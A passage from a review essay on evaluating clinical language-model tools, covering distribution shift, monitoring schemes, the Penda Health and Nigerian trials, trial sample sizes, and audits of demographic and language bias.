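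The largest direct test used general rather than clinical prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned 81 models on prompts from particular periods, groups of users or places. They compared each with a model trained on prompts that matched the test, and the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A losing answer may still be good, so this figure doesn't measure how much quality fell. The models were also small, so the result applies better to specialized tools than to the large general models that many hospitals now use.

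Kellogg and colleagues' argument concerns models that nobody has fitted to a local population, so the most relevant tests use LLMs without fine-tuning. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested two such models on sorting patients' online inquiries into eight categories. Their F1 scores dropped by about 20 points on 497 inquiries from a different platform, twice the drop of a model trained on the first platform's inquiries. Because the LLMs weren't fine-tuned, overfitting to the first platform's patients can't explain their drop. The second set may have been harder to sort, and both LLMs were small, but a hospital that had relied on the first result would still have overestimated the tool's performance.

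Changes over time are less disputed, since Kellogg and colleagues themselves list outdated knowledge among the intrinsic factors. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models do worse on text written further in time from their training data, and *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models know recent guidelines less well than older ones.

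LLMs seem to cope with shift better than many older models, but it can still harm their performance. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) similarly concludes that LLMs tolerate mild changes in their input but can fail abruptly when given a new language or highly specialized jargon. Kellogg and colleagues are right that decline isn't inevitable, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that performance will stay stable.

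### Whether one ability works alike in every task

Pooling results by ability makes sense only if a model's performance on one task helps predict its performance on another. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test of LLMs in clinical consultations, offers some evidence that it does. The ranking of its 11 models and their pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed largely the same on three outside datasets. A stable ranking is only partial support, because every model could get worse at one site without the ranking changing.

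Other results suggest that some of the proposed abilities are too broad. Kellogg and colleagues list outcome prediction under classification, which implies that predicting different outcomes draws on one skill. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, the best LLM without fine-tuning had an AUC of 0.942 for predicting death but only 0.604 to 0.711 on four other hospital prediction tasks. An average of the five AUCs would not describe performance on any one task well.

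The same can happen within a single task. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* found that LLMs used to identify symptoms in notes generalized well to a different collection of notes. Yet one model detected every mention of suicidal thoughts in one collection and only 80% in another. A pooled score for extracting facts could easily hide that gap. McKinney and colleagues give a similar warning about overall scores on tests that combine many tasks.

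### What remains of the disagreement with local testing

Kellogg and colleagues agree with supporters of local testing on several points. They expect LLMs to behave differently across populations, in ways hospitals may not be able to predict. They want hospitals to evaluate each tool before use and to keep separate checks for very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a clinician's review. They also accept that a fix for one task may not work for another. Their scheme is also local in one sense, because a hospital would apply it to its own outputs.

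The remaining dispute is mostly about how to monitor ordinary tasks after launch. Youssef and colleagues want each site to keep retesting its tools, while Kellogg and colleagues think only a minority of uses will need individual monitoring. The better choice depends on where faults come from. A limit on input length can affect every task that uses an ability, but a new abbreviation in one clinic's notes may affect only that clinic. The dose error at Duke resembled both kinds of fault, because it was found in one task but the correction applied to every user.

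A hospital can combine the two approaches by recording each graded output under both its task and the ability it requires. It can then use the same grades to count results for each task and for each ability across tasks. The hospital would still have to decide how many outputs to grade from each task, and it makes sense to grade more from the tasks where an error could do the most harm.

Some organizations already monitor LLMs in other ways. Stanford Health Care writes a separate plan for each AI system, including generative AI, as Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. The plan sets out what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what to do if the results change. Stanford monitors performance because changes in medical practice change the data its systems receive. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded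 AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also evaluates a product as a whole, combining graded answers with clinicians' feedback, technical checks and costs. NHS England's *Draft LLM Evaluation and Monitoring Framework v0.2.2*, a prototype and not official policy, groups its checks by aspect of performance, including whether a model still does what it was designed for.

None of these is a direct reply to Kellogg and colleagues, and apparently no one has published a rebuttal or trial of their scheme. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite it, but only when discussing suppliers' updates. A trial would not be hard to design. A hospital could grade one set of outputs, analyse it both by task and by ability, and see which method found more real faults for the same clinician time.

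## The case for judging these tools by randomized trials

Local testing and capability-based monitoring both rely on someone grading what the model writes. Supporters of randomized trials object that good text is only the first step towards better care. The clinician has to read the advice and act on it, the clinic has to have the right drug or test, and the resulting change in care has to affect the patient's recovery. A tool can therefore give accurate advice without changing patients' outcomes. Because outcomes depend on all these conditions, supporters regard outcomes as the only real proof that a tool suits a place.

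Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, illustrates the gap between advice and action. In 2024 its clinicians could ask an LLM to comment on their notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a later physician review of 1,469 of these records. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%, though some of those notes may have needed no change. Clinicians also often failed to reject bad advice. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

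Clinicians may also lose interest in a tool. Their use of an LLM for decision support fell steadily over a four-week pilot in an emergency department, according to *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*.

A randomized trial decides by chance who gets the tool, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

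### The Penda Health trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Penda's tool, called AI Consult, at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask.

As the officer fills in the electronic health record, AI Consult automatically sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The officer sees a green light if the model finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice.

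Penda adapted the tool to Kenya through written instructions, without training the model further. The instructions summarize Kenyan treatment guidelines, describe the clinics and their protocols, and give examples of each alert colour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff refined them. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert. Staff relaxed the rule on incomplete patient histories after it set off too many alerts, and stopped the tool from asking for tests the clinics couldn't do.

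The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned something from the alerts would probably apply it to every patient. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so the trial needed about 1.5 times as many patients as one that assigned patients individually.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main analysis covered 9,347, leaving out those researchers couldn't reach and those whose visits broke the trial's rules. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A case counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition, without knowing whether the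 officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. Because the interval includes 1, the trial didn't show that AI Consult helped. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

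The notes improved with the tool. When the physicians rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the recorded diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. However, the trial found no difference in whether patients with fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how officers treated high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost.

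The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice weren't clinically justified. A hospital that evaluated only the alerts would have rated the tool highly and missed the main obstacle to its working, which was how officers responded to the advice.

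### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported that slightly more patients in the AI Consult group had a treatment failure, but it also reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% figure is the decrease in the odds of failure after adjustment. In the raw figures, the odds were about 8% higher with the tool.

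The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with differences between clinics.

A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

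| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 200 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 28 of 1,200 (2.3%) | 33 of 1,200 (2.8%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool, because most patients in the tool group attend Clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment largely removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

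Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for differences between officers, which may have contributed to the reversal. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. Assigning officers separately within each clinic would have made the groups more even, but not perfectly even, because Penda's officers work at more than one clinic.

### Differences between the 16 clinics

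A trial at several sites can also indicate whether a tool works better at some than at others. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each clinic averaged only about 12 treatment failures and the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall result.

The researchers measured variation between clinics as the standard deviation of the effect on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate was 0.22, which is low, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.67. A value of 0.01 would mean the tool has almost the same effect everywhere, while at 0.67 the odds ratio could range from 0.2 to 2.8 across clinics. Clinic managers therefore can't tell from the trial whether the tool suits their clinic.

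The results may not apply to other networks either. The clinics were all private and mostly urban, and Penda already gave its staff regular audits and feedback. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier set of computerized reminders, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines at Penda from the national level of 40% to more than 90%. A tool that catches mistakes might do more good in a clinic where staff make more of them, or less good if the staff there don't respond to alerts. Like an external validation, a trial in one place may not predict how well a tool will work in another.

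### An earlier study in the same clinics

Korom and colleagues had studied AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics from January to April 2025, with more encouraging results. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that used it.

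Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

One reason for the gap is that errors in the notes are far more common than bad outcomes. The study's figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits made without the tool, but in the later trial, treatment failed within 14 days for only 2% of patients. Most of the errors evidently did no harm visible within two weeks, perhaps because many minor illnesses clear up whatever the treatment. Even a real reduction in errors might therefore have a very small effect on outcomes.

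The ratings were also uncertain. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and a longer note may make the same care look better. Two LLMs that graded the notes found even larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because an LLM had already checked the officers' notes, so the officers were in effect writing for a similar grader.

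The benefit came partly from Penda's efforts to get officers to act on the software's alerts. At first, officers who could see the red alerts left them unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then coached officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and showed each officer how they ranked. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the other group's share stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% before this campaign and 13% during it. In the randomized trial, the researchers added no incentives for officers to use the tool, which could partly explain the trial's weaker result.

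OpenAI paid for the first study, and several of its employees helped write the paper. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

### Three standards of judgment in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of judging the same advice from a language model. The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and often provide basic care where doctors are scarce. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2026).

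Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan of diagnosis, tests and treatment. The LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then independently examined and treated the patient, so no patient's care depended on the LLM. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans in random order, without being told which was which.

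This is a within-patient design, because it compares two plans for one person. The researchers describe each rating as

rating = patient effect + β × (1 if revised, 0 if original) + c × (1 if read first, 0 if second) + chance variation.

Subtracting one rating from the other removes the patient effect, so the patient's age and severity of illness don't matter. The researchers can then estimate β, the effect of the LLM's advice, from fewer patients than a trial with separate groups would need. But the study can't show whether patients would have recovered better, because nobody received treatment under either of the health worker's plans.

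The researchers judged the plans by three standards. Three academic physicians who had never met the patients read the notes for 59 cases. The physicians at the clinics rated the plans for 450 patients they had examined. The third standard was laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, which the researchers offered to patients with relevant symptoms even when nobody had ordered them.

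| Measure | Original plans | Change after the LLM's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, according to academic physicians (59 patients) | 63% | Down 16 points |
| Plans with an error, according to clinic physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | Down 4 points, within chance |
| Plans with an error, according to clinic physicians (450 patients) | 64% | Down 1 point, within chance |
| Treatment decisions that didn't match laboratory results | 7.4% | Down 0.4 points, within chance |

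The academic physicians saw a clear improvement where the clinic physicians saw little or none. The researchers chose 59 patients whose original plans looked harmful or whose ratings had changed a lot, so the cases weren't typical. But both groups judged the same plans, so the choice of cases can't explain why they disagreed.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians rated this more highly than the clinic physicians did. The study can't show which group was right. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. They also suggest that the clinic physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

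The laboratory results were mixed. After the LLM's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative. They also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, but only one extra test of each kind was positive. In one case, the LLM advised a health worker to check that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

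The health workers reported after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care, but they weren't much better than chance at choosing which of its recommendations to follow. About 53% of all its recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the clinic physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed. This finding casts doubt on the common assurance that a tool is safe because a person makes the final decision.

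### What this means for checks based on reading notes

A reader of a patient's notes sees only what the clinician wrote down. If the clinician didn't ask about chest pain, the notes may describe a consistent and well-treated case of indigestion. An LLM that works from the notes can't detect the omission either. It can make the record more complete and logical, which a later reader will reward, without making it a more accurate account of the patient's condition.

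Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving the LLM the clinic physicians' observations in place of the health workers'. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but more than one of its recommendations per patient would still have moved the plan further from the physician's. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, at least if the physician's plan is the right standard.

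Having graders read the output remains a sensible way to check tools whose main product is a document. Mehri and colleagues in Groningen wanted to know whether discharge summaries were complete and correct, which a grader with the full record can judge. The method is much weaker for decision support, where the text matters mainly for its effect on what the clinician does next. Tests built from local cases have the same limitation when they score only written answers.

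High ratings probably make better care more likely, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. In both Penda studies, notes and plans improved while patients' outcomes showed no clear change. Neither study rules out a modest benefit. A hospital can therefore reasonably reject a decision-support tool because of bad ratings, but it shouldn't approve one on ratings alone.

A clinic can collect information that neither the tool nor the person who wrote the notes had, without running a full trial. It could ask a second clinician to examine a small random sample of patients before seeing the first clinician's record or the tool's advice. It could also offer a cheap laboratory test to everyone with certain symptoms, or phone patients two weeks after the visit.

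Patients' reports can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably expected a prescription and were satisfied once they got it. A clinic that treated fewer outside visits as proof of better care could therefore encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

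### Other trials of LLMs in live care

Other trials have found clearer benefits, but mostly in time and experience. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the consultation.

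Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't. Patients who used the chatbot rated ease of communication 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for those who didn't. Specialists found the chatbot's reports much more useful than the control reports, which gave only age and sex. The researchers found no systematic difference in the specialists' notes on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This suggests that the specialists weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it also gives little reason to expect better health. An overlapping team ran another randomized trial, reported in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), of a chatbot they had designed with the local community.

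Before their trial, Tao and colleagues compared two versions of their chatbot in simulations. They had designed one with patients, health workers and managers, and had further trained the other on local medical conversations. The version designed with local people did better, and they warn that training on local conversations can reproduce poor local habits. A hospital might therefore adapt a tool more successfully by asking patients and staff what they need than by training it to imitate existing care.

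In *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, Cheng (2026) summarizes a trial in which Lukac and colleagues compared two ambient scribes with usual note-taking. The effect on time was mixed and some measures of burnout improved, but both scribes made clinically significant mistakes. Time and burnout matter to a hospital, but measuring them doesn't show whether the notes are safe.

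The comparison group also limits what a trial can establish. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two specially designed chatbots with one that had only minimal instructions, using Google's health app in the United States. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can show whether the special design helps but not whether patients are better off with a chatbot than without one.

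### Rare harms and outdated models

Many trials measure time or satisfaction because serious events are too rare to compare. McKinney and colleagues describe a choice between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the LLM and outcomes, such as death, that matter more but have many other causes.

The number of patients a trial needs rises very quickly as events become rarer. With p₁ as the event rate without the tool and p₂ as the rate with it, a common approximation is

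patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column below is the total for both groups multiplied by 1.5, as in the Penda trial, to allow for patients who share a clinician.

| Difference to detect | Patients per group | Total, allowing for shared clinicians |
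|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 |
| Death or hospital admission falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,800 | 164,300 |

The Penda trial aimed for 9,000 patients because its designers hoped the tool would halve treatment failures. That was optimistic, since officers often followed only part of the tool's advice. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling them at the original trial's rate would take more than three years.

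Rare harms are even harder to rule out. The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths and attributed none of them to AI Consult. But even if the tool harmed none of the 4,693 patients in its group, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. The 14-day follow-up was also too short to detect slower effects, such as clinicians losing skills by relying on the tool.

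Reading a sample of outputs can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The review of 1,000 red alerts found 42 that were unsafe or inappropriate, far more than the number of injuries a trial of that size could detect. It makes sense to use trials to measure overall benefit and expert review to look for hazards.

The other common objection is that models change faster than trials can report. The Penda trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and appeared in June 2026. The Nigerian study appeared in January 2026 and used a model from September 2024. Agweyu and colleagues accept that newer models are likely to reason better, and they describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

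A trial result keeps some of its value when a new model comes out, because the trial also tests the alerts, the training and the habits of the staff. Officers who ignored the old model's advice wouldn't automatically follow a better model's, but the better model might give fewer unnecessary warnings, which could make them more willing to read the rest. How much of the old result still applies depends on whether the main weakness was in the model or in how people used it.

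### Trials that continue while the system changes

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then install it. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) instead propose dynamic deployment, in which the hospital keeps improving the system during the trial and measures its effects throughout.

The trial tests the whole system, including the model, its instructions, the user interface, the users and the procedure for making changes. The hospital collects information such as readmissions within 30 days, the time doctors spend on each note and experts' reviews of the output. If results are poor, the hospital might rewrite the instructions, add a safeguard, retrain staff or switch to another model. It then keeps measuring to see whether the change worked.

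Rosenthal and colleagues cite early drug trials as a precedent. For more than 30 years, some of these trials have used each new patient's result to update the rule that assigns the next patient's treatment. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* discusses a related design for predictive models, the adaptive platform trial. Researchers can add new versions to the trial as additional groups and retire old ones, under rules set in advance.

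Rosenthal and colleagues also suggest that each installation could serve as a kind of local clinical trial, which they think may suit modern AI better than external validation. This idea brings the trial view closer to recurring local validation. They allow for dynamic deployment with or without a control group.

The control group matters a great deal, though. Suppose a clinic updates its tool at the end of the malaria season and then sees fewer treatment failures. Without patients receiving usual care at the same time, it can't tell whether the update or the season caused the drop. To learn whether its tool works, a clinic would need to withhold it from some clinicians or sites, at least for a while.

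Constant updates also make an average result harder to interpret. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients without the tool. If the first version lowers the rate to 1.5%, the second raises it to 2.5%, and equal numbers of patients get each version, the average is 2% and the tool appears to have no effect. The hospital would have to compare the versions separately to notice the problem, and each comparison needs thousands of patients. Dynamic deployment keeps the evidence more current, but it still requires large numbers of patients.

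The choice of feedback also carries a risk. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest patient satisfaction as one signal. If patients like getting antibiotics they don't need, a system that adjusts to raise satisfaction could learn to recommend more of them. Hospitals would need to include measures of correct treatment and watch for cases in which these conflict with satisfaction.

Rosenthal and colleagues describe a framework but don't report a trial that used it. They acknowledge that hospitals would have to pay for the data systems, that outcomes are hard to collect, and that suppliers often don't let customers change the underlying model. They also advise caution where mistakes are especially dangerous, as in surgical robotics, or where no person checks the system's decisions.

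## Whether language models serve some patients and places worse

The result of a trial, or of almost any other test, is an average over the patients who took part. If an LLM works equally well for everyone, testing at each hospital adds little to one good central test. If it doesn't, the central result can mislead. Suppose a tool gives good advice in 95% of cases for patients who write fluent English and in 75% for those who don't. If the second group makes up 10% of patients in a test, the published result will be 93%. A clinic where that group makes up 80% of patients would get good advice in only 79% of cases, and couldn't tell this from the published result.

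A model can handle new data well overall and still serve some patients worse. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on emergency triage, deciding how urgently each patient needs care. The LLMs tolerated changes in the data better than older machine-learning methods but showed biases linked to combinations of sex and race. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats accuracy and stability under race and sex labels as separate properties, so a high exam score can't replace a test of fairness.

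### Two kinds of test

In an identity-swap test, researchers change one detail about the patient in a written case and compare the model's answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to the original case, for example that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the phrase. Other researchers change the patient's writing style instead.

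The alternative is to have health workers write questions from their own practice and local experts grade the answers. This can reveal that a model doesn't know the local diseases or drugs, which an identity swap can't do because it leaves the question's medical content unchanged. But a low score on local questions doesn't by itself show whether the language, the guidelines or something else was responsible.

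### Changing only the patient's identity

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case came in 24 versions, one without a label and 23 that stated the patient's race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The published version grew to 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

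The largest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled homeless than when the same case had no label. Urgency scores differed much less, rising by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale for Black, homeless and transgender patients. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. This is probably the most worrying result, because the patients had identical symptoms and income doesn't affect whether a scan would find something.

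Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, reran 500 cases with GPT-5 and found no improvement on GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Audits that change a patient's identity and compare the answers are easy to misread, because an LLM can give different answers to the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing a word. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for urging caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an audit finds that 10% of decisions change when the patient's race changes,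 much of that could be noise.

Counting changed decisions can also hide a real bias. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected share of changed decisions = average noise rate for the two versions + d²,

where d is the difference between the two versions in the probability of a yes. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs for a white patient and 40% for an otherwise identical Black patient. Noise alone would change the decision in about 49% of pairs, and the bias raises this only to 50%. The direction of the changes is far more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, about 300 would give the opioid only to the white patient and 200 only to the Black patient. Omar and colleagues compared averages over hundreds of cases, so noise is a less serious objection to their results.

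The most careful recent test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026), found almost no bias. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or only implying them through a name, and compared each version with a white man who had the same condition.

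None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. Six differences remained significant when the correction was made separately within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The opioid results were less precise than the pain ratings, and even on the clinician's cases they could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points.

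A pilot for this study shows how a badly built case can hide bias. The pilot cases included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied that score every time. Young and Matthews then removed the scores, since a copied number can't differ between groups.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Omar and colleagues found their largest differences in mental health referrals, and for labels such as homelessness that Young and Matthews didn't test. A model that passes an identity-swap test has been checked only for the decisions and groups the test covers. The relevant groups also differ between countries, and a test built around American racial categories would miss some of the biases that *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found in three Chinese models. Those biases were linked to sex, ethnicity, income and health insurance. One of the models,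 Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

### Changing how the patient writes

A patient's message can affect a model's answer even if it doesn't state who the patient is. For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited messages from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 people who had asked for medical advice on Reddit. In some versions they added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, or hesitant or dramatic wording, and in others they changed or removed the patient's gender. They kept the medical facts the same. They then asked four models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

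The researchers also asked the models about the unedited messages several times to measure how much the advice varied by chance. Beyond that variation, the edits changed the advice on managing at home in about 7% of cases on average, and dramatic wording changed it in 13%. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the errors became more dangerous because the models wrongly told patients to stay at home about 4 percentage points more often. When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

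These figures may not apply to current tools. The models tested were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now old. The smaller Llama model made some of the edits and interpreted all the answers, so its mistakes could have affected the results. Extra spaces and typos are also a crude imitation of how patients with limited English write, since these patients are more likely to choose an unusual word or leave out a detail. A clinic could get better evidence by asking a clinician to rewrite real patient messages in standard English and comparing the model's answers to both versions of each message.

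### Asking the same questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) is a set of 1,000 medical questions in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts checked each translation. The project tested 14 models and compared their accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which have much less digital text, with their accuracy in the other six languages.

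| Models | Accuracy lost in Thai, Swahili and Zulu | Accuracy in those three languages |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.9 to 5.5 points | 79% to 84% |
| Three specialized medical models | 13.6 to 20.8 points | 60% at most |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a general open model | 26.8 points | 60% at most |

Most of the loss in accuracy was in Swahili and Zulu. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 29 points lower in Zulu than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 6 points lower in Thai. Overall scores predicted these gaps poorly. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, another open model, both averaged about 65% across the nine languages, yet Gemma lost only 9.7 points in the three languages with less text.

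The results matter most to hospitals that run open models on their own computers to save money or protect patients' privacy. Such a hospital might choose a medical model because it expects specialist training to help, and then find that the model writes poor Zulu.

HealMed tests how well a model answers in different languages, not whether it knows local medicine, because every version contains the same questions in translation. A model could answer the Swahili questions perfectly and still recommend a drug that no Tanzanian clinic stocks.

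### Questions from Rwandan and Kenyan health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda recorded in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Five models and a group of local doctors and nurses answered the questions, and experts graded the answers to 506 of them on 11 measures, including understanding of the local context.

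In English, the best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged 4.56 and 4.53 out of 5. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the local general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still outscored the clinicians, while Meditron, a medical model, gave unusable answers. The researchers graded different questions in the two languages, so the 0.15-point difference is approximate.

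A similar study in Kenya, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, used 507 local cases and five models. Physicians who didn't know who had written each answer gave the models 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5 for following guidelines, and the Kenyan clinicians 2.86. The clinicians had more than a 90% chance of a good rating on only two measures, relevance to the local context and avoiding bias.

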